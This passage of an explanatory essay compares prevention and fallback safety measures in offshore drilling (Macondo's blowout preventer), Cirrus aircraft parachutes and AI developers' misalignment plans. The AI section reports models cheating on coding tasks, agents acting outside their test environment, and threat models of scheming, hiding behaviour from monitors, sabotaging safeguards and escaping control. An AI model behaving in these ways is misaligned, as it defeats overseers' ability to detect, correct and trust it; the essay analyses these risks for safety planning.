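The cause of the buckling is less certain. CSB concluded that the pipe probably buckled in the first minutes, whereas earlier investigators had assumed it happened days later. On CSB's account, the crew's first attempt to seal the well left a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe, which bent it. Closing the parts of the preventer in a different order could reduce that risk. Hart Energy's *CSB Applies New Term to Explain Macondo Drillpipe Buckling* questions this account and suggests that the flow may have pushed the pipe upwards. On either explanation, this was a common-cause failure, because the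 pressure that made the preventer necessary also disabled it.

Routine tests had missed the wiring faults. The weekly checks covered the parts used in daily drilling, and neither industry guidance nor federal rules required anyone to test the deadman. The blind shear ram also fell short of the manufacturer's published cutting ability for every drill pipe the rig used except the one in place on 20 April, so for much of the drilling the crew could not have relied on it to cut the pipe in an emergency.

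### Two records of reliability

Before the accident the industry had two very different measures of how well preventers worked, one from tests and the other from emergencies.

In *JIP study on BOP reliability 2004-2006*, Sattler and Gallander (2010) summarised almost 90,000 component tests on 238 wells in the Gulf of Mexico, nearly all the wells drilled there with seabed preventers in those years. They concluded that reliability had improved, and that no fault in a control system would have caused a crew to lose control of the well, because each control system had a backup. Clayton (2010) reported 62 failures from what appears to be the same study, four of them serious enough to have allowed an uncontrolled release.

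The study excluded any fault that a crew found before the preventer went into service. Based on its results, the industry asked for fewer tests. One proposal in *Update to BOEM on JIP Study on Reliability of Subsea Blowout* would have raised the maximum interval between pressure tests of blind shear rams from 30 days to 77.

The other measure came from a confidential study that Transocean commissioned from DNV in 2009. The New York Times described it after the accident in *Regulators Failed to Address Risks in Oil Rig Fail-Safe Device*. Among some 15,000 wells drilled off North America and in the North Sea between 1980 and 2006, DNV found 11 cases in which a deepwater crew lost control of a well and then used the preventer. The preventer regained control in six. The Daily Beast's *Oil Rig Last Resort Not So Failsafe* gives the same failure rate, 45%, but dates the study to 2001, which cannot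 be right because the study covered wells drilled up to 2006.

| Evidence | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests, 2004–2006 | almost 90,000 | 62 | less than 0.1% |
| Emergencies on deepwater rigs, 1980–2006 | 11 | 5 | 45% |

The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a preventer has many components. But even if 20 components all had to work, and each failed once in 1,000 times, the preventer would fail only about 2% of the time. Eleven emergencies are a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is wide, from about 17% to 77%. Even 17% is more than eight times the 2% estimated from the tests.

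Better data were hard to find. Midé Technology's *Deep Water Drilling Risk Reduction Assessment* (2010) examined a commercial database of 573 blowouts going back to 1955 and found nothing about the reliability of control systems. Only one case involved a rig with an acoustic backup, which closes the preventer using sound signals sent through the water, and that backup failed because the rig had lost power.

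The regulator at the time, the Minerals Management Service, had other reasons to doubt the preventers. Christian Science Monitor's *Studies suggest MMS knew blowout preventers had 'critical' flaws* (2010) counts at least four warnings about seabed preventers that the agency failed to act on. A National Academies report also found "numerous warnings" to industry and regulators over the previous decade, according to Los Angeles Times' *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill* (2011).

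The industry replies that preventers stop many events that never become news. Redden (2019), in *Fixin' what ain't broke*, quotes Garry Davis, who runs a consultancy on preventers and considers them the most reliable equipment on a rig. In 2009 Transocean alone recorded 121 well control events, 71 of them kicks. An earlier study, *Deepwater Kicks and BOP Performance*, counted 48 kicks in one set of wells. DNV's 11 cases exclude any such kicks that crews handled without losing control of the well, so 45% greatly overstates the failure rate for kicks in general.

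Both sides can be right, because a preventer can be reliable overall and still fail often when the crew notices a kick late. As an invented example, suppose the crew notices 98 of every 100 kicks early and two late, and the preventer fails in 0.1% of the early cases and 45% of the late ones. It would then fail about once per 100 kicks (98 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.45 ≈ 1). It would stop 99% of kicks, but 90% of the blowouts would come from the kicks noticed late. A company that looks only at the overall rate would overestimate how well the device works in those cases.

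The CSB's findings fit this explanation. If the crew is slow to close the preventer, the pressure and flow can exceed what its parts can withstand. Detecting kicks faster therefore makes the fallback itself more reliable. If preventers fail mainly under such conditions, testing them more in calm conditions would help much less than detecting kicks sooner or testing with bent pipe and flowing wells.

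### Personal safety and process safety

On the day of the blowout, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that caused anyone to miss a day's work. That record measured personal safety, which means preventing injuries from hazards such as slips, falls and dropped tools. It did not measure process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control to prevent explosions, fires and large releases. Handrails and gloves improve personal safety but have no effect on whether cement seals a well.

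BP had already received a warning about the difference between personal safety and process safety. In March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, which reported in January 2007 that the company had emphasised and considerably improved personal safety but had not given process safety the same emphasis. Managers had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable at BP's American refineries.

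The CSB found much the same at Macondo. BP and Transocean both measured and rewarded personal safety and achieved low injury rates, but they gave less attention to process safety. Transocean later told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety performance, although nine of the 11 people killed in the blowout were its employees.

Good injury figures can be accurate and still mislead people about the risk of a blowout. A rig with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a blowout each year has a 99.3% chance of getting through seven years without one. A rig with ten times that risk still has a 93% chance. Seven years without a blowout are therefore very weak evidence of which kind of rig it is, and an injury record is even weaker evidence, because injuries and blowouts mostly have different causes.

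Earlier incidents had provided more useful evidence. On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, the crew responded late to a kick in the same well. BP did not use its incident reporting system to look for the underlying causes. In the two years before Macondo, gas had also erupted from the riser on two other Transocean rigs. Transocean noticed then that its crews were not following company policy, but did not correct this across the company.

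Better policies alone would not have been enough, because neither BP nor Transocean made sure that anyone followed its existing rules for reducing risk on the *Deepwater Horizon*. BP had a process for assessing major accident risks but did not apply it to rigs it hired, and its contract with Transocean did not extend BP's safety management system to the rig. This neglect affected both prevention and fallback, since it left the crew without a procedure for testing the cement and left wiring faults in the deadman undetected.

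### Capping stacks and the well control rules

BP needed 87 days to stop the flow from the well. *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts* (Tyagi, Smith and Bourgoyne, 2011) examines four of its attempts. BP first lowered a steel dome over the leak, but the dome clogged with icy crystals of gas and water. It then tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well against the flow, which also failed. In July it fitted a capping stack, a new set of valves, on top of the failed preventer and closed it. Finally, it pumped in mud from above in a "static kill", which worked because the well was no longer flowing.

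Oil companies have since set up shared organisations that keep capping stacks ready for use in the Gulf. If a stack had stopped the Macondo flow after 20 days instead of 87, and the flow had been steady, about three-quarters of the oil that spilled would have stayed in the ground. But the stack would not have saved any of the 11 people who died on the first night, so crews still need good cement, early detection and a working preventer.

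The federal rules changed on both sides of the central event. In 2011 the government gave offshore safety to a new agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), separate from the one that sells drilling leases. Its well control rule of 2016 covered well design, cementing and monitoring as well as preventers and seabed containment. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026) traces the later changes:

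| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | BSEE brings the requirements for preventers and well control together and tightens them |
| 2019 | BSEE relaxes some of them, after reports that it had granted 1,700 waivers |
| 2023 | BSEE tightens some again |
| 2026 | BSEE proposes to relax some reporting duties |

BSEE's assessment of the 2019 rule has changed with the government. In 2023 the agency said the rule had weakened certain safety provisions, and required preventers to be able to close and seal a well at all times against the highest expected surface pressure. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (February 2026) emphasised that the 2019 rule had left most of the 2016 rule unchanged, and proposed going back to one of its deadlines.

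The 2026 proposal is narrow and would leave the equipment requirements unchanged. Companies would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a preventer failure, and would send some failure reports only to a third party that collects them for BSEE. They would also keep proof of their independent inspectors' qualifications on file instead of submitting it. BSEE expects no harm to safety and estimates that the industry would save $43,441 a year. By early October 2026, it had apparently not issued a final version. The main risk is probably slower learning about how reliable preventers are, because failure reports are among the few sources of evidence.

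CSB objects more broadly to the American approach, arguing that the separate safety management rule adopted after Macondo mostly requires companies to complete certain activities, without making them show that the activities reduce the risk of a major accident. It also warns that the newer tests of deadman systems could still miss faults like those on the *Deepwater Horizon*.

In July 2026 the government recombined BSEE with the leasing agency to form the Marine Minerals Administration. The existing rules stay in force, according to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration* (2026). The government expects the merger to improve safety and efficiency, but critics quoted in Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026) say it reverses a key reform made after the accident.

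A larger change to fallbacks may come in the Arctic. The government says its proposal to revise the requirements for exploratory drilling off Alaska would reduce unnecessary regulation (Schuler, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*, 2026). Under the proposal, companies would no longer have to keep a relief rig on standby (Alaska News, *Arctic drilling rule would make relief rig optional*, 2026). A relief rig drills a second well into the first so that its crew can plug the blowout from below. In the Gulf, a company can usually borrow a rig from nearby, but off Alaska the nearest one may be weeks away and sea ice may block its route. A capping stack might stop the flow sooner, but it needs ships that can reach the site and a wellhead strong enough to hold it. If the blowout damages the wellhead, the company would still need a relief rig.

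## Parachutes for light aircraft

Pilots have to use an aircraft parachute early for it to work well, much as drilling crews have to close a blowout preventer early. Cirrus Aircraft, an American manufacturer, fits a parachute to every aircraft it sells. Critics have argued that the parachute tempts pilots into flights they would otherwise avoid, which would be a case of risk compensation.

Loss of control in flight causes more fatal accidents in general aviation (roughly, all civil flying except by airlines) than anything else, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025). Engine trouble, unintentionally flying a working aircraft into the ground and unintentionally flying into bad weather also rank high. These causes can combine. For example, a pilot who enters cloud may lose all sense of which way is up, and then lose control.

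If the central event is the in-flight emergency, weather checks and instrument training are prevention and the parachute is a fallback.

### How the parachute works

The idea for Cirrus Aircraft's parachute came from a mid-air collision in 1985 that killed one pilot and that the other, Cirrus co-founder Alan Klapmeier, survived. The company's *Guide to the Cirrus Airframe Parachute System (CAPS)* (2021) describes how the system works. Anyone aboard can deploy the parachute by pulling a red handle in the cabin ceiling, which takes about 45 pounds of force. A small rocket then pulls the parachute out from behind the baggage compartment, and its lines reach full length in less than two seconds. A ring on the lines keeps the canopy partly closed until the aircraft has slowed. The aircraft descends at up to 1,700 feet a minute and hits the ground about as hard as if it had fallen 13 feet. The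 seats, landing gear and airframe absorb much of the impact.

Cirrus tested the parachute within these limits:

| | Earlier models | Heavier fifth-generation models |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost from level flight | 400 feet | 561 feet |
| Height lost from a one-turn spin | 920 feet | 1,081 feet |
| Highest speed tested in flight | 133–135 knots | 140 knots |

The parachute has worked outside these limits. Two pilots survived after using it at 187 knots, but it failed at about 270 knots. In August 2025 the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association reported Cirrus's advice to use the parachute at 2,000 feet or higher, but at any height if no other option is survivable.

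The parachute also helped replace the proof of spin recovery that the FAA's certification rules call for. In a spin, a stalled aircraft rotates as it falls. Cirrus gave its aircraft a wing that makes spins less likely, and the FAA accepted the wing and parachute together as being as safe as meeting the spin rules. The only approved way to recover a Cirrus from a spin is therefore to deploy the parachute.

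The rocket that deploys the parachute introduces a new hazard. The US National Transportation Safety Board warns in *On-Scene Hazards of Ballistic Parachute Recovery Systems* that the rocket can injure rescuers if it hasn't fired before or during a crash.

### Accidents with and without the parachute

*Cirrus Airframe Parachute System and Odds of a Fatal Accident* (Alaziz, Stolfi and Olson, 2017) examined 268 Cirrus accidents from 2001 to 2016, nearly all in the United States. *Social Acceptance of Increased Usage of the Ballistic Parachute System* (Kirby, 2020) examined 290 American accidents up to August 2018 and separated out those in which the aircraft was at least 500 feet up, high enough for the parachute to work.

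| Accidents | Parachute used | Fatal | Parachute not used | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (Alaziz and colleagues) | 57 | 8 (14%) | 211 | 82 (39%) |
| With enough height (Kirby) | 51 | 2 (4%) | 52 | 33 (63%) |
| Without enough height (Kirby) | 9 | 5 (56%) | 178 | 46 (26%) |

(Kirby's text and table differ by one case on how many deployments belong in each of the last two rows.)

Alaziz and colleagues adjusted for weather, phase of flight, cause, terrain and the pilot's age. They found that accidents were 3.0 times as likely to be fatal when the pilot did not use the parachute (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.8). The odds of a fatal accident were 13.1 times as high (4.5 to 38). Odds are the number of fatal accidents divided by the number of non-fatal ones, and they exaggerate a difference in risk when the outcome is common.

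Before adjustment, the odds ratio was only 3.9, much lower than the adjusted ratio, because 93 of the 211 accidents without the parachute happened during taxiing, take-off or landing, when people rarely die and the parachute has no time to open. About 64% of the other 118 accidents were fatal, which is close to Kirby's figure.

Other biases probably make the parachute look better than it is. A pilot whose engine stops at 5,000 feet has minutes to decide, while one who flies into a hillside in cloud may have no warning. The second crash counts as an accident "without the parachute", although the pilot had no chance to use it. About half of the deployments followed a cause unrelated to the pilot, such as a mechanical fault, compared with 16% of the other accidents. The adjustment for cause and phase of flight only partly corrects for this, because it does not account for how long each pilot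 had to react.

The records also leave out many emergencies that ended well. A pilot who glides to a runway after an engine failure may have no accident to report, but one who uses the parachute almost always damages the aircraft, which puts the event in the database. In some of the 49 non-fatal deployments, the pilot might have landed safely without the parachute.

Late use has the opposite effect on the results. In six of the eight fatal accidents with the parachute, the pilot seems to have used it too low. Kirby largely removes such cases by sorting accidents by height, so the 4% partly measures how well the parachute works for pilots who act in time. The gap between 4% and 63% is probably too wide for selection alone to explain. The parachute very probably saves lives when pilots use it early, but neither study can establish how many.

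### A disappointing first decade

The safety record of the whole Cirrus fleet was much less impressive. In December 2011, Aviation Consumer's *Cirrus Examined* compared 11 popular models using more than 500 accident reports. Cirrus aircraft had about 3.3 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, roughly half the general aviation average of 6.3. But 83 of their 172 accidents were fatal, the highest share of any model in the survey. Their fatal accident rate was about 1.6 per 100,000 hours, compared with an average of 1.2.

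The Diamond DA40, another modern four-seater, had a rate of only 0.42, according to AVweb's *Cirrus Safety*. This comparison is unfair to Cirrus. AOPA's *Truth in advertising* points out that Cirrus aircraft are faster and that their owners use them mostly for transport, so their accidents involve more energy and happen more often at night or in cloud.

The Columbia, later called the Corvalis, is a better match for the Cirrus because it is also fast and its owners also use it for long trips in cloud. It had no parachute, yet its fatal accident rate was slightly lower than the Cirrus's. The pilots who had accidents in the two types had similar experience. But there were only about 700 Columbias, so one or two more accidents would have changed the result.

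One explanation is that Cirrus pilots took more risk because they had a parachute. Aviation Consumer found some of them notably willing to fly in difficult weather with little experience, but saw similar judgement among pilots of other models.

A simpler explanation is that many pilots did not use the parachute. They had used it only 31 times, in about 18% of accidents, while nearly two dozen fatal accidents appeared to involve a stall or spin. An edition of the handbook from Cirrus Design, as the company was then called, told pilots to use the parachute only when nothing else would protect the people aboard. Rick Beach, a safety specialist at the Cirrus Owners and Pilots Association (COPA), later estimated that more than 125 people had died in accidents where the parachute would probably have worked but nobody tried it.

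Both explanations may be true. A parachute could encourage a pilot to take off in bad weather, and that pilot could still hesitate to pull the handle. The parachute would then lead to more emergencies without saving many of the people in them.

### Training pilots to use it early

The Cirrus fleet had its worst year in 2011, with 16 fatal accidents. Cirrus and COPA changed their training in 2012 so that pilots would consider the parachute first instead of last. AOPA's *How Cirrus radically reduced fatal accidents* describes the methods. Pilots decide before a flight when they would use the parachute, and call out during the climb when they are high enough for it to work. Cirrus and COPA also encouraged pilots to applaud those who used it instead of second-guessing them. Some insurers helped by waiving the owner's deductible after a deployment.

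In accidents where the aircraft was high enough for the parachute to work, pilots used it 37% of the time before 2013 and 77% afterwards. By 2014 the fleet had three fatal accidents in more than a million flight hours. Aviation Consumer's *Cirrus at 25* gives a rate of 0.78 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for the three years to 2017, about half the first decade's average. The rate for general aviation fell less over this period, from 1.2 to between 0.80 and 0.98, depending on the source.

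The newer Cirrus record looks better or worse depending on the comparison. COPA's *Cirrus Accident Statistics* lists 0.99 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for non-commercial fixed-wing flying in 2016, but 2.53 for personal and business flying. It warns that comparisons between models are unreliable without good estimates of hours flown. Durden (2025), in *Cirrus Safety*, counted six fatal accidents worldwide in 2024 among more than 10,000 aircraft, but Cirrus declined to give him the fleet's hours. If the fleet flew at least a million hours, as the company had claimed for earlier years, the rate was no higher than 0.6. The FAA's estimate for all general aviation in 2024 was 0.68.

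### What each change achieved

The fatal accident rate is the accident rate multiplied by the share of accidents that are fatal. In the first decade this was about 3.3 × 48% = 1.6. In 2018, according to Aviation Consumer, Cirrus aircraft had 2.7 accidents and 0.6 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours worldwide, so 22% were fatal. The change in the accident rate alone would have lowered the fatal rate to 1.3, while the change in the fatal share alone would have lowered it to about 0.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from accidents becoming less deadly, which is consistent with pilots using the parachute more. These figures are rough, because the earlier ones are mainly American and the later ones cover a single year.

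In Kirby's data, the share of all accidents that were fatal fell from 34% before 2013 to 21% afterwards. If, in both periods, accidents with enough height for the parachute to work were fatal 63% of the time without it and 4% of the time with it, its increased use would account for about two-thirds of the fall. This estimate depends on those two percentages, which suffer from the selection problems described above.

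The 2012 training cannot explain the earlier improvement. According to AVweb's *Cirrus Reports Dramatic Accident Reduction*, the company put its fatal rate at 2.6 in 2004, well above the average for the decade. Beach also noted that by about 2015 the Cirrus accident rate had been falling for ten years. Cirrus was already trying to improve pilots' judgement in this period. Flying's *Cirrus Training* reports that Klapmeier wrote to every owner in November 2006, after a string of fatal accidents in bad weather. Better judgement and growing experience with the aircraft are both plausible causes of the early fall, and nobody has separated their effects.

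The later courses taught judgement and parachute use together, and no comparison group learned only one of them. The parachute is probably the main reason accidents became less deadly after 2012, while judgement contributed more to any fall in the number of accidents.

### Whether pilots became bolder

In 2019 about 80 Cirrus owners answered an Aviation Consumer survey, and most denied that the parachute led them to take risks they would otherwise avoid. One owner suggested that people might deny this to avoid giving critics an argument. Beach said that he flew more direct routes over inhospitable terrain because of the parachute, but had not changed his decisions about weather. Travis Klumb, a Cirrus executive, told AOPA that the parachute lets pilots fly in situations that others avoid in single-engine aircraft, such as at night in cloud. So at least some pilots use part of the extra safety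 to make more useful flights. This can be reasonable if they and their passengers accept the remaining risk.

If pilots had become much more careless after 2012, a larger share of accidents should have happened at heights where the parachute works, since it gives no reason to be careless on a runway. In Kirby's data this share was 35.6% before 2013 and 35.4% afterwards. The share with a pilot-related cause fell from 81% to 72%, though that could be chance. Total accidents in the SR22, the more common Cirrus model, rose after 2013. Cirrus and COPA blamed inexperienced buyers of used aircraft for the rise. Landing accidents, in which the parachute is no help, made up a large part of the overall record. This evidence counts against a large change in behaviour after 2012, but it cannot show whether pilots had been bolder from the start.

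If having a parachute made pilots bolder, the extra accidents could cancel its benefit. By Kirby's percentages, if pilots used the parachute in 37% of accidents with enough height, about 42% of those accidents would be fatal, compared with 63% if no aircraft had a parachute. The number of such accidents would have to rise by about half to cancel the benefit. If pilots used it in 77%, only about 18% would be fatal, and the number of accidents would have to more than triple. Risk compensation was therefore a much greater threat to the parachute's value when pilots were reluctant to use it.

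### The evidence from cars

The best-known claim about risk compensation concerns cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied American rules of the 1960s that required equipment such as seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict deaths without the rules, and found that the actual number was about the same. He argued that drivers had responded to the rules by driving more dangerously, so that more pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars.

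Later work mostly found smaller effects or none. *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) showed that Peltzman's result depended heavily on how he set up his statistical model. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared American states as they introduced seat-belt laws. If belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but the study found no significant increase. Belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated.

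Anti-lock brakes provide better evidence that people compensate for safety equipment by taking more risks. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?*, compared Munich taxis with and without these brakes. The two groups had similar numbers of accidents, and drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully.

In *Risky Business* (2000), James Hedlund offers a way to reconcile these results. He expects people to compensate when they notice a safety measure and feel its effect, have something to gain from more risk, and are free to change their behaviour. Taxi drivers with better brakes meet all these conditions because they can feel the brakes working and earn more by driving faster. Drivers hardly notice an energy-absorbing steering column, so it should cause little compensation.

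A Cirrus pilot can see the parachute handle, can make more trips by accepting worse conditions, and usually decides alone whether to fly, so pilots are likely to compensate for the parachute to some extent by taking more risk. But they do not feel the parachute working on an ordinary flight, and they will probably lose the aircraft if they use it, so they have less reason to rely on it than a taxi driver has to rely on brakes.

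### Organisations as distinct from individuals

Most of this research is about individuals, so applying it to organisations requires some inference. Managers usually know which fallbacks they have paid for, but they learn about how well these work mainly from documents and tests. A taxi driver learns what the brakes can do by using them every day, whereas an oil company could overestimate its blowout preventers for years if no emergency revealed the mistake.

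Organisations often have a stronger motive than pilots to take more risk, because the managers who approve a larger load or a shorter test are usually not aboard the aircraft. These managers may also share in the extra revenue while others bear most of the harm. Insurance can similarly weaken a household's reason to prevent a loss.

Pilots and companies differ most in how freely they can change their behaviour. A pilot can decide in seconds to continue into cloud, while a company may need several people to agree, and any of them can object. Regulators can also set limits that the company may not change. But a rule can increase risk when protection is added, as when an inspector raised the *Eastland*'s passenger limit because it had new lifeboats. Regulators who want a new fallback to reduce the total harm should not automatically raise the permitted level of activity when a company adds one.

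## How AI developers divide effort against misalignment

AI developers have to divide their safety effort with far less experience of accidents than shipowners or aircraft manufacturers have. The hazard is misalignment, and the central event is a model acting against its instructions.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that can use software tools on its own, to speed up a program, and the agent tries to read files it has no permission to open. Training is prevention because it might have kept the agent from trying, while access limits, monitoring and shutdown are fallbacks because they take effect only once it tries.

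Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published plans that include both measures to prevent misalignment and fallback measures. The plans differ in what they rely on if training fails.

### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They count harm as misalignment only if the system knowingly goes against its developer's intent. If an AI system overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs repair, they call that a mistake, and they expect ordinary testing to deal with most mistakes.

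The first line of defence is to train a model that does not pursue the wrong goals. Developers first improve their ability to judge the model's work, using other AI systems to help assess work that people cannot easily check. They then train the model on those judgements and look for the kinds of situation where it needs more oversight to behave well everywhere.

The second line of defence assumes that the first has failed. Developers treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues emphasise monitoring because more capable AI should also make better monitors. They warn that developers may not want to train a model on its monitor's reports. Such training would be meant to prevent bad behaviour, but the model could learn to hide it instead, which would disable monitoring as a fallback.

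Both lines also assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort. If that holds, developers can test their methods on today's models and correct them as they go. A sudden jump could make the training methods and the monitoring outdated at the same time. The plan leaves the new risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for later work.

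DeepMind has a separate safety framework, and *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) compares its February 2025 version with the other companies' policies. The framework describes a level of capability at which automated monitoring is no longer enough, because a model might hide its abilities or sabotage the safeguards. The comparison lists only safety training, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and "future work" as DeepMind's protections against misalignment.

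### Anthropic's bumpers

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, put forward a different plan in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. He doubts that researchers will learn how to align models reliably before very capable ones arrive, but thinks they can catch a misaligned model and fix it. The plan works like this:

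1. Train the model with existing methods.
2. Audit it at several points in several ways, for example by examining its internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If an audit finds a warning sign, look for the cause.
4. Go back to an earlier stage of training, change the process and try again.
5. Repeat until the audits find nothing, or change plans if the model keeps failing in the same way.
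6. Release the model gradually, keep monitoring it, and return to step 3 if new signs appear.

With the central event used here, the audits are a second layer of prevention because they take place before anyone relies on the model. Only the monitoring in step 6 is a fallback. If the central event were instead the training of a misaligned model, the audits would also be a fallback.

Bowman gives a small example from Anthropic's work. The company tested partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7, found signs of cheating on coding tasks, and partly corrected this by adjusting the training.

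He does not consider any one audit method reliable, but he expects that about half a dozen, each done thoroughly, would together catch any dangerously misaligned model of roughly human-expert ability. He admits that this is not guaranteed, and that taking this approach largely means giving up on confident, principled arguments for safety.

One weakness is that a misaligned model can pass by luck, which is more dangerous the more often training goes wrong. Suppose the audits miss 1 in 100 misaligned models and never reject a good one. If half of all training attempts go wrong, only about 1% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If 99 in 100 attempts go wrong, then 10,000 attempts produce 100 good models and 99 misaligned ones that pass, so about half of the passing models are misaligned even though the audits are just as accurate. A long run of failed attempts should therefore make a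 company less confident in the model that finally passes.

Repetition can also weaken the audits, because developers who keep adjusting the training until a model passes may select one that evades the tests. Bowman thinks an excellent set of audits might remain reliable for thousands of rounds, but that a handful of rounds could be too many for a company with only two or three auditing methods.

If the audits miss a misaligned model, the plan relies on monitoring after release. Bowman would also build external safeguards more selectively than DeepMind's second line implies, depending on how misaligned the model appears to be. This saves effort when the audits are right, but when they miss a misaligned model, the company releases it and may also have prepared fewer safeguards against it.

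### OpenAI's list of safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, promises not to deploy very capable models until there are sufficient safeguards against severe harm. The comparison of the three companies lists five safeguards against a misaligned model:

- the model lacks the ability to carry out long, harmful tasks on its own
- it applies human values without being told to
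- it follows instructions
- people and systems oversee it effectively
- the design of the surrounding system contains it

The second and third are prevention, and the last two are fallback. The first amounts to a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous, which will stop being true as models improve. OpenAI therefore relies on oversight and containment if training fails in a capable model.

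The online forum review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but called the proposed safeguards inadequate. The review also objected that the framework generally doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

OpenAI has since put more emphasis on the period before release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers some internal uses of models in which a model might evade oversight. In August, after OpenAI's agents had acted outside their test environment, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was tightening isolation, network access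 and permissions across its research systems, and preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

This change matters because a promise about deployment does not protect anyone from a model that misbehaves during training or testing. To guard against such a model, developers need the fallback ready before they know whether prevention has worked.

### Figures on the division of effort

The plans describe methods but do not show how each company divides its staff or money between prevention and fallback. Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025, since rewritten, gives one figure for effort. Anthropic expected 5–10% of employees to work on security and related tasks for its more dangerous models. That work is mainly meant to stop outsiders from stealing a model, although some of it, such as access control, would also restrict a misaligned one. The figure does not include training or audits,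 so it cannot be used to calculate a ratio of prevention to fallback.

The policies give a rough idea of priorities. All three companies' policies focus more on misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, than on misalignment. DeepMind's technical plan does the opposite, with about 39 pages on misalignment and 15 on misuse, according to page references from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. Page counts are a poor measure of effort, but they show that a company's priorities can differ between its policy and its research.

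AI also lacks official risk estimates comparable to those for nuclear power. In July 2025, the Institute found that none of the seven companies it reviewed, including the three discussed here, had published a plan with a numerical estimate of how likely it was to succeed. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has divided its effort sensibly without at least rough estimates of how often models will misbehave and how often the fallback will fail.

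### Early systems or much stronger ones

Bowman and DeepMind both write mainly about the first very capable systems. Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that most of the danger comes later. He criticises AI control, the research field behind DeepMind's second line of defence. AI control aims to prevent disaster even if a model is scheming, that is, deliberately trying to get round the safeguards.

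Wentworth begins with a two-stage model in which developers first build AI of roughly human ability and later build superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone has already solved the hard problem of aligning it. Proponents of control hope that developers can safely use the early systems to solve that problem.

He accepts that early AI might scheme successfully, and considers estimates of a 2–20% chance sensible. But he thinks a different failure is more likely, in which a company asks its early AI how to align superintelligence and gets what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely test the answer, because the real test is to build a superintelligence. The company believes the problem is solved and goes ahead with building one.

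In this story the AI has not deliberately deceived anyone. It may have flattered the researchers by supporting their favourite ideas, or managers may have acted on a simplified version of a good answer. A safeguard that looks for scheming would find nothing, which might even make the company more confident.

Wentworth's objection applies to prevention as well as fallback, because he also doubts that most current training methods will carry over to superintelligence. The disagreement is therefore partly about which event to treat as central. If that event is the release of a misaligned superintelligence, making early systems safe is useful mainly because those systems can help prevent it.

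One reply to the essay adds invented numbers. Let the risk of disaster be 10% at the first stage and 99% at the second. Humanity has to survive both, so the chance of success is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%. Suppose a billion dollars spent on control halves the first risk to 5%, while a billion spent on aligning superintelligence lowers the second from 99% to 98%. Either one roughly doubles the odds of surviving its own stage, but the effects on overall success are very different:

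| | No extra spending | First risk cut to 5% | Second risk cut to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving both stages | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| Chance of failure if these were two layers and one was enough | 9.9% | 4.95% | 9.8% |

Control adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success, and alignment adds 0.9, or 18 times as much. Even perfect control would raise the chance only to 1%, because the second stage would still almost always fail.

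In the bottom row, the same probabilities describe two layers of protection, whose chances of failure multiply (f × q). Halving the 10% halves the danger, while cutting the 99% to 98% barely changes it. When stages must all succeed, their chances of success multiply, and the weakest stage has the most room for proportional improvement. A planner who confuses the two cases could spend the money where it helps least.

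Wentworth also considers a longer sequence, in which each generation of AI has to help align the next. If there were five such steps and each had an 80% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed only about a third of the time.

The writer who replied with the toy numbers thought both billions were well spent, including the one for control, because so much was at stake. Together they would raise the chance of success to 1.9%. The numbers support Wentworth on which problem should come first, but they do not justify ignoring the other.

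### Replies in favour of control

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main advocates of control, replied below the essay. He called the essay a reasonable account of control's limits but said it did not justify giving control less than, say, 20% of safety research. He thinks preventing early systems from escaping or sabotaging research is useful almost whatever one expects to come later. He presents control as only one part of a plan.

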